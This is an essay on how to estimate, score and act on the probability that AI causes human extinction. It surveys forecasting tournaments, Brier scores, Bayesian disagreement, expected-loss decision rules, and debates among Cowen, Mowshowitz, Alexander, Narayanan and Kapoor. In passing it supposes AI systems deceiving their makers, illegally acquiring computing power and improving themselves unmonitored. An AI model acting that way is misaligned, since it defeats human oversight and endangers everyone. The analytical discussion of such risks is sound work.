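Participants in the tournament also made dozens of shorter-run forecasts, and some of those about AI can now be checked. The participants underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, in July 2025, sooner than either group had expected.

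The experts did better than the superforecasters at forecasting the pace of AI, which weakens one piece of advice in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who trusted the tournament's figures should prefer the superforecasters' estimates, because trained generalists had beaten subject experts in past research.

That doesn't make the experts right about extinction. An estimate of the risk combines the chance that powerful AI arrives by 2100 with the chance that it then kills everyone, and forecasts of AI progress bear mostly on the first. Suppose a superforecaster got to 0.38% by giving powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 0.76% chance of killing everyone if it did. If recent progress convinces her that it will certainly arrive, her estimate doubles to 0.76%, which is still only about a quarter of the experts' 3%. Faster progress could also leave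 less time for safety research and so make powerful AI more likely to kill everyone, but we can't work out how much more likely from an AI's mathematics medal.

Forecasts of AI progress are also only as useful as their definitions. In 2024, more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

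### Refuting and scoring a forecast

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must rule something out, so that an observation could refute it. A p(doom) of 10% seems to fail this test, and so does one of 0.1%, because both are compatible with either doom or survival. The claim that AI will never kill everyone does rule something out, but nobody would be left to observe the refutation. So a critic who dismisses forecasts of doom as untestable can't treat safety as the established alternative. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a similar objection, asking how they could be confident that restricting AI would probably increase the risk if forecasts of that risk were so unreliable.

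This reply applies equally to both sides, but it doesn't make either forecast testable. Popper knew that an observation can't strictly refute a probability, and proposed that scientists agree to treat a sufficiently improbable result as a refutation. That works for a claim that a coin is fair, because anyone can toss the coin a thousand times. If people were still alive after a given date, the rule would also refute a forecast that AI was 99.99% certain to kill everyone by then, but not a forecast that put the chance at 10%.

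Forecasters score probabilities instead of trying to refute them. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2036 and another gives 60%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the first scores 0.1² = 0.01 and the second scores 0.6² = 0.36. If one does, they score 0.81 and 0.16.

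If humanity survives, a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance will score much better than one who gave it 60%, but that is weak evidence that she was right. She gave survival a 90% chance and the other forecaster gave it 40%, so survival favors her by a factor of 2.25. An observer who began evenly split between them should move to about 69% in her favor. Even if 60% had been the right figure, she would have had a 40% chance of getting the better score. Nobody would be alive to score the forecasts after extinction, so the lower forecast gets the better score whenever anyone can calculate it, and a forecast of zero gets a perfect score.

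A single score is mostly luck, so forecasters usually judge one another on many questions. They check calibration, which means that about 20% of the events a person called 20% likely should have happened. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long record won't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but the second never says less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, this habit affects only one question in a hundred. They calculate that the two would have to make around a trillion forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of a better Brier score.

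That total is so high partly because they give the two people different questions, which lets luck outweigh the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. A tournament made up only of rare events would need far fewer. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events should expect about three of them to happen, and if her figures are right, there is less than a 5% chance that none will. So people can detect exaggeration of rare dangers in general, but they can't tell whether someone who is well calibrated on floods and coups is also well calibrated on superintelligence. As Narayanan and Kapoor say, being good at calling elections wouldn't make anyone believe a forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land.

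Predictions about events along the way are more useful. Suppose a worried forecaster has a p(doom) of 10%, a skeptic has one of 0.1%, and both predict whether an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down a national power grid by 2030. The worried forecaster gives the attack an 80% chance and says her p(doom) would rise to 12% if it happened. To be consistent, she must then lower it to 2% if the attack doesn't happen. The skeptic gives the attack a 1% chance but would raise his p(doom) to 5% if it happened. By 2030, one of them will have a much worse score on the attack prediction, and at least one will have good reason to change their p(doom) substantially.

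Good questions of this kind are hard to find. Researchers interviewed experts to generate some, then asked eight superforecasters how much each answer would change their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI. The new questions that would resolve in 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The sample was small, but the result suggests that much public forecasting about AI has little bearing on p(doom).

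### Whether there is a right number

A writer on LessWrong goes further, arguing that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't derive one correct p(doom) from the evidence available now. He calls a probability "canonical" if every reasonable scientific framework gives roughly the same figure on that evidence. The chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact is canonical because astronomers who start with different guesses all have to account for the same observations of orbits, and their estimates converge.

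He argues that the evidence about AI doesn't force people's estimates to converge. By Bayes' rule, a person's new odds are their old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much better one theory predicted the evidence than the other did. Suppose one theory is that AI will deceive its makers and destroy them, and another is that institutions will adapt and keep it safe. If both predict the same events up to today, the ratio is 1, so a person who began at 9 to 1 in favor of doom and one who began at 1 to 9 both keep their original odds. Some evidence could even move their estimates further apart, because a model that finds many software flaws might look like a weapon to one and a repair tool to the other.

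He sees a separate problem in the definition of doom. If it includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite period of observation can confirm it, since humanity might still recover later. People have to decide which outcomes count as doom, and the probability depends on what they include. This is much less of a problem for a forecast like Hubinger's, which was about AI killing all humans.

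One commenter objected that the inhabitants of a planet no meteor has ever hit could surely estimate their chance of extinction if they saw an object the size of the Moon heading straight for them. The writer agreed, because the inhabitants all accept the same physics, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. The commenter also thought that ordinary facts about algorithms, economics and politics already contain enough information for an ideal reasoner to settle the matter. The writer replied that even a large amount of data doesn't help unless the rival theories predict different data.

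He is right about that, but he assumes the theories make the same predictions. People who expect AI systems to deceive their makers and people who don't should expect different results from experiments that researchers can run now. The argument is strongest against precise figures, and he doesn't claim that any number is as good as any other. He proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a warning sign, such as an AI illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power, and on which way each would revise their estimate if the sign appeared.

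## How the number bears on decisions

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone can settle whose estimate was right. How precise their estimate needs to be depends on the decision.

Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose AI has a probability p of causing a loss L, and a safety measure costs C and removes a share r of the risk. The measure reduces the expected loss from pL to (1 − r)pL, a saving of rpL. It is worth taking when that saving exceeds C, that is, when p is greater than C/(rL).

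Say that inspecting AI laboratories costs $1 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a $1,000 billion catastrophe. The inspections are worth their cost if p(doom) is above 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. Someone with a p(doom) of 60% expects them to save $60 billion, and someone at 5% expects them to save $5 billion, so both should support them despite their disagreement about the risk. Someone at 0.1% expects them to save only $100 million and should not support them.

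A trillion dollars is only about $120 for each person alive, and a higher value for L would lower the threshold further. Like p, the share r is a judgment. It depends on how likely doom is with and without the measure, which is why Yudkowsky wants people to give probabilities conditional on what they do.

The result changes if the measure also means giving up large benefits. Suppose a pause in AI development costs $1 billion to enforce and removes the same tenth of the risk, but also delays medicines and other benefits worth $50 billion that would have arrived before any catastrophe. The total cost is $51 billion, so the threshold is 51%. The person at 60% should still support the pause, while the person at 5% should oppose it.

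The LessWrong post *Guys I might be an e/acc* does a similar calculation in lives. It assumes that a pause would halve p(doom) from 10% to 5%, which would save 400 million expected lives in a world of 8 billion people. But the pause would also delay human-level AI, and another 600 million people would die in the meantime. The calculation counts no ordinary deaths after human-level AI arrives, so the pause would lead to 200 million more expected deaths than it prevents.

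With those figures, a pause that halves the risk saves lives overall only if p(doom) is above 15%, so it doesn't at the writer's 10% but easily does at Mowshowitz's 70%. The writer adds that the verdict depends on values, because the pause also halves the chance of human extinction. Someone who thinks extinction would be worse than 12 billion deaths, because it also prevents all later generations, should favor the pause even at 10%.

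### Cowen and the plane

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks people should not argue about AI in these terms. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (March 2023), which the Free Press later reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he wrote that nobody can predict the longer-term effects of a radical new technology. When printing began, he argued, nobody foresaw that it would bring the scientific revolution and the writings of Lenin and Hitler, yet anyone replaying history would keep the printing press. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific future, including extinction, as a distant possibility. He also suspects that people argue themselves into pessimism because it is easier to describe how everything ends than how a complicated world holds together.

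Cowen doesn't claim that AI is safe, and he has funded some alignment research. He expects readers to ask whether they should board a plane if they are radically uncertain that it can land, and he answers that nobody can stay on the ground. Americans have enjoyed decades of physical safety and slow technological change, and he thinks this period is ending whether or not they build AI. In his view, building it would at least bring them its benefits, help with other existential risks, and a longer lead over China. He sees no prospect of an international agreement. That May, in an interview he shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he added that people worried about AI were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that was far from certain.

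Mowshowitz answered the essay passage by passage the same month. He agreed with Cowen about almost every earlier invention and found the direct risks of GPT-4 acceptable. But a printing press has no goals and can't outthink its owner, whereas he expected an intelligence that was faster and smarter than people, and could copy itself, to take control of the future by default. He would refuse to board the plane even if he were 90% confident it would land. If everyone had to fly eventually, he would work on airline safety first.

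He then put numbers on Cowen's worry about China, though he said he did not endorse them. In his example, humanity has a 50% chance of dying if America builds advanced AI quickly, and a 75% chance if America leaves it to China. If there is really no third option, he wrote, perhaps America should go ahead with a heavy heart, but people should not "pretend the 50% risk is undefined and therefore almost zero."

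In that example, a p(doom) of 50% is a reason to build AI, because the alternative is worse. An agreement between the two countries that cut the risk to 20% would reverse that conclusion. Mowshowitz doubted that such coordination was hopeless, and thought treating it as hopeless would make the race faster and less safe.

The decision rule makes his point more general, because the choice depends on p(doom) even when the person making it declines to name a probability. A government that accepts the figures for the inspections but rejects the inspections is acting as if p(doom) were below 1%, even if it says it doesn't know the probability. Outsiders can't always work out its p(doom) from the choice, since it may doubt that inspections work or may reject expected loss as a guide.

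### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Scott Alexander is harsher in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, where he accuses Cowen of reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, so he also thinks it will probably be fine, but he says the argument would be bad even if AI turned out wonderfully.

Alexander tries three stronger versions of Cowen's argument, using the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The first starts from the fact that nothing has killed humanity so far. But no starship has ever come before, and with AI, people can choose whichever record suits them. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions, but a more intelligent species of early human has replaced the one before it about a dozen times. The second version counts extinction as one of a hundred possible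 outcomes and so gives it 1%. By that method, the estimated danger from the starship would fall whenever someone thought of another harmless reason for its visit. The third treats any unproven danger as zero. He compares this to early in the Covid pandemic, when doctors reassured people that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between humans. There was no evidence because nobody had yet done a study.

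These replies weaken Cowen's claim that extinction is a distant possibility, like every other future. Each route to extinction may be unlikely, but p(doom) is the total probability of all of them. If AI could kill everyone in a hundred mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 0.2%, the total would be 20%.

None of the three versions includes Cowen's argument that the old stability is ending anyway. It is his best argument because it doesn't require AI to be safe. But it does require some comparison of probabilities, so Cowen can't rely on it and also refuse to make that comparison. If AI helps with other existential risks but brings one of its own, people should go ahead with it for that reason only if it removes more risk than it adds.

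### Policies for any p(doom)

Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the estimates have no reliable basis, accept that forecasts of doom may help companies and other private decision makers, but they object to governments using them. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts AI has to explain the decision to those it harms, such as companies that would benefit from openly released models, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not an adequate explanation.

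Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials understand the numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts put numbers on vague fears and that policymakers then interpret those numbers just as vaguely.

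They advise choosing policies that suit a range of estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. Such a policy has no net cost, so C in the rule is zero or less and nobody needs to estimate p. Better security at AI companies might qualify if it prevented enough ordinary theft to pay for itself. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

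Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked why they wanted policies that help "even if the risk is negligible" without adding "even if the risk is high". He thought they were treating an unknowable p(doom) as evidence for a very low one. Mowshowitz had the same complaint in the summer of 2024. He agreed that people shouldn't take the estimates too seriously, and said he mostly sorts people into about five rough groups. But he expected the next step would be to treat the risk as 0%, which doesn't follow.

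Five groups are enough for many decisions. To decide on the inspections, someone only needs to know whether p(doom) is above 1%, and to decide on the pause, whether it is above 51%. Byrnes's question also reveals a real drawback of the advice. Suppose a free measure removes 1% of the risk. At a p(doom) of 60%, a government that adopts only this measure saves $6 billion but passes up the inspections, which would have been worth $59 billion after their cost.

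The argument about legitimacy still holds, because it concerns what the state owes to people it restricts. But letting companies go ahead also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. If a new system might kill everyone, a government that permits it relies on the belief that the system is safe enough, and reasonable people reject that belief too.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that the rule would require too much. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify stopping AI development. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Mowshowitz replied that the comparison does not apply. He is right about estimates like his own, since a 70% risk, or even a 1% risk, is worth taking seriously without infinite stakes. The comparison is stronger against estimates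 far below 1%.

Since then, the two sides have found some policies they both support. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) endorses independent audits and transparency from developers. It also calls for keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own and for preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. AI 2027 is a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, and people can support these measures whether or not they find it plausible. Some of the measures would burden developers and would be hard to justify if the risk were negligible.

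Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further in taking advanced AI seriously. They call it transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will adapt more slowly, which will limit its effects. They complain that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics assume superintelligence would overcome all such limits. The critics therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. Kapoor and his co-authors want many defenses, with society's resilience to harm at the center and aligning the AI itself as only one of them.

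They give no p(doom), and much of this plan works without one, because recovering well from accidents and attacks benefits a society whatever causes them. But they want early warning of recursive self-improvement, and plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If later agents passed, someone would have to decide whether resilience was still enough, which would depend on how likely the AI was to overwhelm it.

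### Small probabilities

Small changes in the risk of extinction can matter a great deal. In 2026 Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers joined its advisory panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they will save over eight million lives in expectation. That figure assumes a cut of 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. Removing a thousandth of a 10% risk would save about 800,000 lives in expectation.

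Gowers says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position on the risk. He had avoided the subject partly because he feared what he might feel obliged to do. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. His case for the institute requires much less certainty, because the work would take only a few mathematicians' time. Even if they achieved a thousandth of the reduction he imagines, they would save about 8,000 lives in expectation.

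The 0.1% is still only an assumption, and the philosopher David Thorstad objects to treating such assumptions as harmless. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". Someone makes a bold claim about the future and, when a critic says the evidence is weak, replies that even a 1% chance of its being true is enough. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues this way when it says that even a 1% chance of building, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive is grounds for precautions. The argument works for a reader who accepts the 1%, but one who puts the chance at one in a billion first needs a reason to raise it.

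Thorstad argues mainly against the claim that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", with high existential risk now and very low risk for perhaps a million years afterward. If the claim is true, preventing extinction is enormously valuable because humanity has a very long future to lose. He compares it to a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. That would be terrible, but he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless such futures are possible but only one can happen, so most must have tiny probabilities.

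He adds that the errors multiply when people use the gambit several times. Suppose a campaigner assumes a 1% chance of catastrophe and a measure that removes 1% of that chance, with a loss of 1,000,000 at stake. The expected saving is 100. If both figures should have been 0.01%, the expected saving is only 0.01, one ten-thousandth as much.

Richard Yetter-Chappell, a philosopher whom Thorstad criticizes, replied that he had only been explaining how expected value works. He said his 1% was an illustration and that the time of carols is nowhere near as credible as the time of perils. He is right that a high-stakes claim can't be dismissed just by showing that it's improbable, but Thorstad is right that someone has to argue for the 1%. Mowshowitz does argue for his figure, so the complaint applies less to him than to anyone who says "even 1%" without arguing for it.

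*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay in the newsletter From the New World, argues for much lower figures. It criticizes people who doubt every particular story about AI doom but still give doom at least 1%, as if no probability could be lower. It argues that probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1. The chance of getting all heads is less than one in a million with 20 fair coins and less than one in a trillion with 40. The essay adds that earlier scientific and industrial revolutions all ran into diminishing returns well before producing anything like superintelligence.

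The coin example shows that a very low probability can be reasonable, but only for someone sure that the coins are fair and land independently. If there is a 1% chance that all of them have two heads, the chance of 20 heads is slightly over 1%, and adding more coins barely lowers it. The essay answers a related objection by saying that historical patterns and mathematical models deserve trust until someone produces contrary evidence. One reader offered as contrary evidence that *Homo sapiens* was smarter than the other human species and exterminated them all. Someone who thinks this is the right precedent could accept everything the essay says about large systems and still put p(doom) close to 1.
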